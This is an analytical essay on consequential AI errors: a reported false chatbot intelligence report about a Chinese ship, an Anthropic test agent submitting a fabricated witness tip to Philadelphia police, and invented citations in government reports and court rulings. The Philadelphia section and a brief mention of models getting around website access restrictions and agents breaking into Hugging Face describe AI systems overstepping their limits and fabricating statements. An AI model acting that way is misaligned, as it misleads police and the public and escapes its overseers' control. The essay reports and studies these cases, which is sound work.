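Nobody has explained who discovered the mistake or what made them look. CNN refers only to "officials". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, but this appears to be a misreading of CNN's sentence, in which the analyst compiled the intelligence report.

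The words "entirely false" could mean that officials learned what the cargo really was, or only that they found nothing in the manifest or the intercepts to support the chatbot's conclusion. The second finding would justify calling off a boarding, but it would not prove the claim false. Nobody boarded the ship, so no American search established what it was carrying.

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. Neither it nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately reply to AFP. An unnamed defence official told the Daily Beast that the department does "not comment on specific intelligence reports" or on alleged operational planning. This refusal is weak evidence either way, because the department would probably give the same answer whether the story was true or false.

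### How close the episode came to a war

The phrase "almost started a war" spread worldwide within a day. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) properly attributed it to one source. Other versions exaggerated the claim or changed its details, which did not require a language model. TechSpot wrote in its subheading that the US military "nearly" attacked the ship, although CNN had reported plans to intercept and board it. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) attributed the words to "CNN's sources" in the plural. Two weeks later, Slashdot's headline, *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), moved the event from the spring to September.

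All these articles derive from CNN, so they add no independent evidence. Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’* (2026) collects reactions, mostly from journalists, that add none either. Travis Akers, a retired Navy intelligence officer, blamed "pure incompetence" at the Pentagon but did not claim to know anything about the case beyond the story. On 2 October Slashdot still described the incident as not independently verified.

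CNN's four anonymous sources are good evidence that the military planned to intercept the ship. They agreed on this, and the details about boarding parties and aircraft are specific enough that they would have been easy to deny if wrong. However, because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how they knew this. All four could have heard it in the same briefing, in which case they count for little more than one source. Some were also openly critical of the way the military is adopting AI, which gave them a reason to stress the danger. They may still be right, but their account of what happened is more trustworthy than their judgment of it.

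The claim about a war is such a verdict. For it to be true, someone would have had to give the final order to board, the crew or the Chinese government would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to keep escalating. A source inside the US military could know how close the order was, but could only guess at the later steps. CNN wrote more cautiously that any operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling" into armed conflict.

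Earlier cases suggest that a boarding alone would probably not have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but no fighting followed. Brittiney V cites a Wall Street Journal report that US special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in late 2025, seized parts of Chinese origin bound for Iran's missile programme, and let the ship continue. Neither case is an exact parallel, because the *Yinhe* was searched by agreement and the later vessel may not have been Chinese. In the spring of 2026, armed Americans would have boarded a Chinese ship during a regional war without a valid reason.

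The Maritime Executive judges that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but that the episode was "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught the error in time. That seems about right, though it understates how late the correction came. The evidence supports calling the case a near miss for an armed boarding, but it does not show that a war was close.

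### The argument over chatbots in military analysis

In January 2026, months before CNN's story, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy meant to turn the US military into an "AI-first" force. Officials argue for faster adoption because the United States collects enormous amounts of raw intelligence, and software can shorten the time between receiving information and acting on it. They also say the country must not fall behind in case it ever has to fight China. The Jerusalem Post reports that the strategy would give about three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading models at every level of classification. Hegseth also promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

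The department's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people to use appropriate judgement. People did stop the ship operation, but aircraft were already in the air, and it is unclear whether any procedure required them to check or whether someone simply had a doubt. CNN's sources described adoption as decentralised, with different organisations using different tools and safety procedures and no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Analysts are under growing pressure to use AI to send out reports faster, according to TechSpot, and one source said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before.

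American intelligence officials knew that the tools were unreliable. The headline of Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) already included their advice to treat generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend". Such a warning works only if each analyst remembers it under a deadline, and it does not help a reader who does not know that a chatbot was involved.

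Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. His remarks appear in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an article about the selection of targets for air strikes, one of which was a school. Shanahan also said that targeting had withered as a profession over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. This makes rapid adoption of AI riskier, because models multiply the number of claims that need checking without adding people to check them.

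A common safeguard is to keep a human in charge of the final decision. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the agreement but argues that the information reaching leaders is a harder problem, because AI inside and outside command systems may give them false confidence in that information. The ship case is a small example of this problem. As far as is known, people made every decision about the operation, but they relied on a false document until the final check.

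Chinese commentators used the case to call for cooperation. According to Feng, Shen Yi of Fudan University told the state-run Global Times that the two countries could, without sharing algorithms or military models, set up mechanisms to stop technical failures from becoming security crises. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the old intelligence practice of checking information against several sources. In the United States, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender cited the incident in a Guardian opinion article, arguing that policymakers pay too much attention to hypothetical superintelligence and too little to unreliable systems already in use where mistakes have serious consequences.

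Jake Steckler, a US Army veteran and researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, told TechCrunch in written comments that AI tools are useful in the right settings and with the right protections. The Ukrainian site InternetUA published his comments in translation. He wants military personnel to understand how uncertain a language model's output is, especially when a decision could lead to the use of force, and he counts intelligence analysis among those decisions. He also warns that putting speed of adoption above everything else will probably cause incidents that destroy the troops' trust in the systems, which would slow adoption in the end.

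That last point is effective because it accepts the Pentagon's goal. But if verifying a chatbot's answer took as long as doing the analysis by hand, safeguards would cancel the gain in speed, and commanders would be tempted to skip them. The check on the ship report was apparently short, since officials managed it in the final stage before a boarding. The analyst could have gone back to the same intelligence before sending the report out, which would only have delayed it.

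## The false murder tip sent to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that Anthropic was running in an automated test, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia Police Department. The model was working as an agent, and it wrote the false statement and sent it to the police itself. No person had a chance to doubt the statement first, unlike in the Birmingham and US military cases, where an employee had asked a chatbot a question and passed on the answer.

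The basic facts are much better established than those about the Chinese ship, because Anthropic and the police have both confirmed them. Anthropic has logs of the test, and the police found the tip in their website's records.

### The task and the gap in the instructions

Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, fast models. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes it as particularly effective at coding and at computer use (operating software such as a web browser much as a person would). In the July test, its job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the company's account in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model had to think of something a visitor might do on a page and then do it. The pages were on the live web, and one was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where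 the police collect tips about open homicide cases.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, buy things, enter personal data or send anything "destructive". The company later acknowledged that the list did not cover forms in general. A ban on all forms would have left the model with little to do, since even using a search box usually submits a form. The gap would hardly matter on most websites, but on a police tip page, sending the form is the only action that has consequences.

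It is debatable whether the model broke the last of these rules. Novaknown's headline, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), implies that it did. In computing, though, "destructive" usually means deleting or overwriting something, and the tip did neither. Anthropic treats the problem as a gap in its instructions but does not excuse the model entirely. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category for "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", so the company evidently expects a model to stop before submitting such a form even when no rule mentions it.

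The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case." The supposed witness recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page around the time in question, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

None of this could be true, because the writer was a computer program and had not been on a Philadelphia street. The stranger could not have matched the page's description of the perpetrator, because the page contained none, as Anthropic pointed out in a passage reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The message also included a request for a reply but no phone number or address. The model may have left those fields blank because of the rule against entering personal data. If so, this safeguard made the message look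 more like one from a nervous witness who wanted to stay anonymous.

### Eighty-one days

The tip entered the website's records at 11:27 p.m. The police say that it was marked as spam and never went to homicide investigators. Novaknown reports more specifically that the email announcing the tip landed in a spam folder. According to ABC News, officials did not explain why the tip was marked as spam. The empty contact fields or signs of automated traffic may have triggered the filter, but it could also have been luck, so it is unclear whether the filter would stop another tip like this one.

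Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, but a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The two sides also met on 8 October, which may explain the difference. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) also reports a meeting. The department searched its records and found the tip only after Anthropic's warning.

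The public learned of the false tip on 9 October. Sergeant Eric Gripp of the Philadelphia police told reporters that Anthropic would publish a report that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though by its own dates 81 days passed between the submission and the warning.

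For 72 of those days Anthropic did not know what its model had done. That was mainly a failure of monitoring, because the company had a complete record and had not noticed what was in it. The other nine days are harder to justify. The log contained the text of the tip, so nobody needed a long review to establish that Claude had not witnessed anything, although a technical review makes sense when a model may have broken into a server, and Anthropic was investigating several such incidents at the same time. On 28 September the company also had no way of knowing that the tip was in a spam folder, and for all it knew a detective might have been working on it. Anthropic could have sent a short warning that day with little effort.

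To its credit, the company reported an error that the police would probably never have traced. The tip was written in the first person and had no label showing that software had produced it, so its origin was lost on arrival, without anyone copying or reformatting it. Only the sender had a record of where it came from. The West Midlands inspectors could question the people who had handled the claim about the invented football match, but a Philadelphia detective would have had only an anonymous message.

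### If a detective had read the tip

A detective would probably have tried to identify the writer of the tip, failed, and put it aside, though this is a guess. The message gave no name, no exact time and no description of the stranger, and its only place name came from the department's own page.

The phrase "matching the description" could have led the police to do more work on the tip. Detectives often withhold details of a crime so that they can tell real witnesses from people who have only read about it. The page had no description of a suspect, so the phrase might have suggested that the writer knew something unpublished. That could have been reason enough to knock on doors in the street again, or to ask a court for records showing who had sent the message. If the records had led to Anthropic, the police would have discovered the truth themselves, after a good deal of wasted work.

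The tip might also have complicated a prosecution years later. American prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused, and a report of an unidentified person near the scene could qualify. An anonymous note this vague would be weak evidence, but lawyers on both sides might have had to argue about it.

A wrongful arrest was very unlikely because the tip did not point to anybody. But a model writing a typical witness statement could just as easily add the colour of a car or a description of a man's jacket, which might fit a real person who lives nearby. An agent can also visit far more pages in a night than a human prankster.

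The police saw no sign of a breach in their systems, and Bonifacic (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that the tip "does not seem to have diverted police resources". The case is a near miss only in a weak sense, because a response was possible but nobody had begun one. By contrast, aircraft had already taken off in response to the false report about the Chinese ship.

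### A reaction to the disclosure

The tip prompted no reaction when it was sent. All the anger came twelve weeks later, when people learned of it. Landymore (2026) reported that anger in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, whose summary states that the model submitted the tip and "didn't inform them for months". Readers could easily conclude that Anthropic had kept quiet all that time, although it had known about the tip for only nine days.

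Philadelphia police objected that software had presented "fabricated information" as coming from someone who knew about a killing. The complaint was reasonable even though the tip had wasted no investigator's time. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, quotes the department as saying, "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers." The police did not disclose which murder the tip concerned, so relatives of the victims listed on the site could not tell from the public statements whether it was about their family's case.

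The story got more attention because it came out after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Associated Press presented the tip as the latest example of AI models "acting in unintended ways". Anthropic's report also covered more alarming behaviour, including models that got around access restrictions on outside websites. The tip probably attracted its own headlines because a lie about a murder is easier to understand than a misused access token.

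Conrad Stosz, an official at the AI oversight lab Transluce, said it was encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but that they showed the need for independent verification. Bot Mutiny took his remarks from TechCrunch. The tip supports his point about verification well, because the police did not know they had it in their records, and its discovery depended on the company's decision to search its logs and report what it found.

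### Hallucination, role-play or task completion

The tip fits the usual definition of a hallucination. The phrase about the description resembles the invented birthdays and dissertation titles in the experiments by Kalai and colleagues. Witness statements often contain such a phrase, and the model added it although the page contained nothing for it to refer to.

Unlike the models in those experiments, the model in the Philadelphia case was not asked for a true answer. It had to make up a task for a page it had reached at random. Few people who reach a page about a murder at random have information about it, so almost any task that involved filling in the tip form would require inventing a witness.

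Anthropic prefers a similar explanation, writing that Claude appeared to be "producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. On that view, the tip is like the made-up customer a programmer enters to test an online shop, which is harmless unless the shop is real and somebody ships the order. The company has an interest in this milder interpretation, and it added that its view of these cases might change with further analysis. Still, the text of the tip supports it, because someone trying to mislead detectives would have given them a false lead to follow, and the tip contained none.

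Role-play explains what the model wrote in the form but not why it submitted it. It probably did so because its assignment was to perform tasks as well as invent them, and completing the form meant sending it. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That describes the tip poorly, because nothing had blocked the model.

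These distinctions matter a great deal for preventing another false tip, though they would make no difference to a detective reading the message. The standard remedies for hallucination, giving a model better sources or training it to admit what it does not know, would not have helped much here. If asked directly whether it had seen a suspect in Philadelphia, Claude would almost certainly have replied that it was an AI and had seen nobody. If the model was producing sample text, developers need to keep such text from reaching real recipients, or teach models to recognise when a form will send it to one.

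Adding the missing rule against submitting forms may not be enough, though it is the obvious remedy if the main cause was the drive to finish the task. Another case in Anthropic's report suggests why. According to Fortune, a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website "instead of stopping before submission", which implies that it was supposed to stop. A block in the browser software would be more dependable than an instruction because it works whether or not the model follows the rule.

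### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also took some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. These measures would have prevented the July test from reaching the police, whatever the model wrote.

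The company also built software to block such actions, and says the software stopped every case in the report when tested on them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the developers already knew what those cases looked like. A false tip is also harder to recognise than an attack on a server. A request containing a false witness statement has the same format as one containing a true statement, so a filter has to identify what kind of page the model is on or hold back every submission.

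Finally, Anthropic is modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. It conceded that for now training cannot solve the problem by itself, which is why most of the changes restrict what the model can access rather than change its judgement.

A model that practises offline on copies of web pages cannot contact a police department, but its developers learn less about how it behaves on the real web. And most of the measures apply only to Anthropic's own tests and internal agents. The company sells Claude Haiku 4.5 to businesses and developers, who can connect it to live websites. Their protection depends on the limits their own software places on what an agent may submit, and on whether later models have learned not to fill in witness forms.

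## Invented sources in government reports and court rulings

A citation to an invented book or court ruling includes an author, a title, a year and often a page number, so a reader can usually find out within minutes whether the source exists. Even so, governments have published such citations, and judges have signed rulings that relied on them.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026 the South African government published a Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for public comment. The 86-page draft, which the cabinet had approved, proposed an AI Ethics Board, an AI Safety Institute and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI. News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) found that at least six of the draft's 67 references were to sources that did not exist. One entry cited an *AI Policy Journal* that the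 journalists could not trace. Others named real journals whose editors could find no such articles. An organisation called Article One had already sent the minister a letter listing six fictitious sources, according to MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026).

The communications department at first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. But on 26 April its minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, as quoted in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

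The department suspended two officials, who later acknowledged using ChatGPT while editing the draft. They had not disclosed this at the time, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee on 26 May that the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish. When the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious entries had really come from Chile, she would not confirm it.

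The explanation does not fit the known examples well. Of the five invented titles that News24 printed, four mention South Africa and the fifth mentions Africa. A Chilean policy would have had little reason to cite "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa". A model adapting the Chilean text might have changed the country in the titles, but then the false titles would have been invented during the drafting in Pretoria.

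The policy's main proposals probably did not depend on the invented articles, because creating an ethics board or an insurance fund is a political choice that no journal article could prove right. Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reports that Malatsi told the committee much of the content had not faced significant challenge. That is weak evidence, since he had withdrawn the draft 16 days into a two-month comment period. Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped News24 check the references, expected people to doubt the whole document. This is the more serious damage, because readers can't tell which statements about South Africa came from research and which came from a chatbot.

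Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts to review the draft and, among other tasks, replace the flawed citations. New citations will improve the policy only if the experts also reconsider the sentences the old ones were meant to support. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that the department first planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, but Malatsi now promises one by March. He also said his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. Malatsi's explanation of how the references still got through is the headline of Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026).

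Within days of the withdrawal, a second South African policy had the same problem on a larger scale. News24 found that 102 of the 148 references in a white paper on immigration were fake, according to allAfrica. The department responsible said in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* that someone seemed to have generated the list after the paper was written, because the text did not cite any of it. If so, the policy cannot have relied on the invented works, and the list served only to make the paper look researched. The department withdrew the list, kept the policy and hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released.

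### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In Australia, the invented references came from Deloitte, which the government had paid for independent assurance. In December 2024 the employment department commissioned the firm to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and government policy, and delivered its final report in July 2025.

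Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed more than a dozen references to works that do not exist, according to *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) includes a list of four of them that a journalist asked the department about on 22 August. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them cited on five pages. Crawford confirmed that she had written neither, although she had published blog posts with similar titles. The third was an untraceable article attributed to Carolyn Adams. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under a false title.

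The report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court case in which Deanna Amato challenged Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The quotation therefore concerned the same question as the review, whether a government computer system was treating people lawfully.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. After finishing the review, Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, for two publishing tasks. They asked the software to shorten a summary of the Amato case. They also gave it the full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations in the required style. Staff checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

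A model asked to complete a citation may fill any gap with whatever such entries usually contain. This risk is easy to miss in both tasks, because the staff supplied the facts and asked mainly for layout. The invented Crawford entries had publishers and page numbers, which blog posts don't have, so a reasonable guess is that the software turned her posts into books.

The employment department was angry about Deloitte's explanation as well as the errors. Deloitte had told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, replied that "at no point" had Deloitte told her department that generative AI was the cause, and that it had mentioned only poorly transcribed citations. She demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over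 a fifth of the contract's value. Deloitte agreed, according to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*.

A corrected version went online on 3 October, just before a long weekend, as Region noted. Its new passage on AI describes a different use. According to the press article reproduced in *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the passage discloses the use of a tool based on GPT-4o that the department had licensed. The department had approved that tool for analysing software code. Deloitte's list of changes mentions no disclosure about the citations or the Amato summary. Readers of the corrected report can therefore learn that AI was involved but misunderstand where it was used.

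Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings or recommendations. This is believable for the technical findings, which came from examining the system's code. The legal and policy arguments are less secure. According to the journalist's list, Deloitte cited Carney's article in support of a principle of software design, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Rudge also pointed out that the corrected report sometimes replaced one fake reference with several real ones, which he thought suggested that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. This is plausible, although an author under scrutiny might also add references out of caution.

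Rishniw privately warned Deloitte that the errors could undermine "the substance and credibility" of its analysis. The public note on the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

### Clues from the United States and Newfoundland

In May 2025 the *Make America Healthy Again* report, by a commission under the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cited several studies that did not exist. Some web addresses in its reference list contained a marker that ChatGPT adds to its sources, which is much more direct evidence of a chatbot's involvement than a failed search for a cited study. The government blamed formatting and insisted that the substance was unchanged. But some researchers complained that the report had also misrepresented studies they really had written,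 a problem that replacing the fake titles would not fix.

A ten-year education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least 15 false citations. One was to a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. The film does not exist, but the same entry appears in a university's style guide as a made-up example of how to cite a film. A hurried checker who searched for the title could take the style guide as confirmation. The plan's recommendations, which included teaching pupils to use AI ethically, also drew on public consultation.

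### From *Mata v. Avianca* to more than 2,000 cases

A government can keep a policy after its references turn out to be invented, since it may have had other reasons for adopting it. Courts have less freedom to keep a ruling that cites invented cases. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, judges are supposed to follow earlier rulings, so a precedent is often the reason for a decision as well as evidence for it.

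The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, which Charlotin describes in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a penalty of $5,000 and made the lawyers write to every judge they had falsely named as the author of a ruling. The database also has a few entries from the weeks before this case, including an appeal in Australia and a filing in Brazil.

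Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began the database in April 2025. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin normally adds a case only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not usually enough, though he makes some exceptions for judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not count fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

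Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the 1,492 US entries as of October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. About 20 named neither, and these included expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges.

British figures are much lower. The barrister Matthew Lee reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that his tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of those cases, which did not involve invented law, a police officer had asked Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into the most "tear-jerking" statement possible. The Court of Appeal left the offender's sentence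 in place but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

### When a judge relies on an invented case

Invented cases usually get no further than a lawyer's brief, because the other side or the judge finds them. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, two of them ended up in the trial judge's order. The husband had obtained a divorce after informing his wife only through a published notice. She asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The judge refused, relying on the two invented cases.

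The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have written the order. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft an order, which they then edit or just sign. This saves courts time, but it also makes it easier for an invented case to end up in a ruling. Once the judge has signed, the text carries the court's authority, and nothing in the legal reasoning shows that one side's lawyer, or a chatbot, wrote it.

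The wife appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. Lynch's reply did not address this. It cited 15 cases, 11 of them invented or irrelevant, and used one of the invented cases to support a demand that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. On 30 June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated (cancelled) the order and sent the case back to the trial court. It fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed. The judges wrote that the irregularities suggested the use of generative AI, but made no finding about how the false cases got into the order.

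The appeal established that the reasons for ruling against the wife had no basis in law, though not that she was right about the notice. The order would have stood if she had lacked the money or patience to appeal.

In the two federal cases of 2025, the errors came from the judges' own staff. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion attributed quotations to real rulings that did not contain them and misstated the outcomes of three cases. A lawyer for the company wrote to him about the errors in July, and he withdrew the opinion the next day. Lawyers in another shareholder suit had already cited it to support their case. If he had not withdrawn it, later rulings could have repeated the false quotations and cited a real opinion as their source.

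The same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named plaintiffs who were not in the case, quoted words that were not in the law, and relied on statements from people who did not appear in the court record. After the state's lawyers asked him to clarify the order, he issued a corrected version and blamed the mistakes on clerical error.

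Neither judge publicly mentioned AI until October, after Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had written to ask about it. Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his rules. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. As with the invented football match in Birmingham, the cause became public only after an outsider with the power to demand answers had asked.

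Both judges had a procedure for checking citations, and both said their staff had skipped it. An ordinary check might still have missed some of the New Jersey errors, because the cases were real. Someone has to search the ruling for the quoted words to catch a false quotation, and read it to catch a misreported outcome.

Indian courts have disagreed about whether a ruling that cites invented judgments can stand. In August 2025 a junior judge in the state of Andhra Pradesh rejected an objection in a property dispute and cited four judgments that an AI tool had made up. She told the state's High Court that she had never used such a tool before and had believed the citations were real. The High Court accepted that she had acted in good faith and upheld her decision because it considered the legal reasoning correct. In February 2026 the Supreme Court put the lower court's decision on hold and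 said that basing a ruling on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely an error.

The High Court's argument resembles Deloitte's, that the conclusion is sound despite the invented sources. It deserves more weight from a court that has considered the question again than from an author vouching for its own work. As in the Indian case, Wingate reconsidered the question. In August 2025, after more argument from both sides, he blocked parts of the Mississippi law for longer, so the errors probably did not decide the outcome. In Georgia nobody had redone the analysis with real cases, and cancelling the order was the only fair result. Even so, the Supreme Court had a good reason to be strict. People who lose in court are entitled to the actual reasons, and they can't appeal effectively against invented ones.

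No one knows how many rulings cite invented sources. The few known ones came to light because a losing party who had a lawyer or was unusually persistent checked the citations. The winner has no motive to report a fake case that helped, and most trial court orders are never appealed.

### Who checks the references

In litigation, opposing lawyers are paid to find fault with a brief. They have reason to check whether each cited case exists and supports the argument, and they can report problems to a judge who has the power to punish the other side. This exposes invented cases quite well, which is one reason courts have produced thousands of documented examples and governments only a handful. The difference is therefore not good evidence that lawyers and litigants use AI more carelessly than officials do.

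Readers of policy reports usually care about the recommendations. Malatsi's office argued over the text of South Africa's AI policy without opening the bibliography, and the cabinet approved it. In Australia, the client accepted Deloitte's report and put it online. Journalists, a campaigning organisation and an academic who knew the literature eventually found the errors, though nobody had hired them to look. They found the South African references in two weeks and Deloitte's in about seven. Fake AI citations in a national AI policy also make an unusually attractive news story, and invented references in a report on a subject like rural drainage might go unnoticed for years. The review that Home Affairs ordered may better show how common the problem is, if the department publishes the results.

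Relying on opponents to check citations has weaknesses too. People without lawyers, who are involved in many employment tribunal disputes, may not know how to look up a case. Checking also costs the innocent side money, as Judge Linda Kevins of New York noted in a ruling described in Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*. She added that fake opinions could harm the reputation of the judges named as their authors. Free tools have made checking cheaper. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers some that compare citations with real court records, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

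People also tend to trust some parties more than others, so an opponent might well check a case cited by a self-represented litigant more carefully than one cited by the Crown. In late 2026 a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court in London. The precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to the Guardian article quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

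### Penalties and court rules

American courts have punished lawyers in several ways. The cases below come from Vaquill's summary of the court orders, except the last, which comes from *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026).

| Case | Penalty | What the lawyer did after the error |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | $5,000 | Made misleading statements to the court |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, 90 days of it served | Kept quiet, then blamed an intern |
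| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | $110,204.38 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the claims about the law |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension | Corrected the filing without disclosing AI use |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware, 2026 | $2,500 | Removed the quotation marks from false quotations but kept the inaccurate account of the cases |

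The courts often objected more to the cover-up than to the original mistake. In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that candour might have led to a lighter penalty. This is a sensible use of sanctions, because an honest correction immediately removes the false case from circulation. The lawyers in the Oregon and Delaware cases made corrections of a kind, but they left the invented law in place and removed the detail that made it easy to detect.

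Most penalties are small. Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. It found a professional sanction in 116 entries. Some of the dollar amounts are the opponent's legal fees, not fines. Such sums hurt a lawyer working alone more than a large firm, although being named in a published ruling may hurt either more than the money.

Some lawyers have kept citing invented cases. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned one who had promised to stop and then cited more "at the end of the very next sentence", according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. People who represent themselves have no law licence to lose, but courts can fine them, order them to pay costs or dismiss their claims. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were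 right on the merits.

Courts disagree about whether they need special rules for AI. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court already vouches for it under Rule 11 of the federal rules of procedure, whichever tool produced the text. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered making lawyers certify their use of AI and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit required certification for two years, but only from the firm it had punished in *Lnu*. One US state now requires filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

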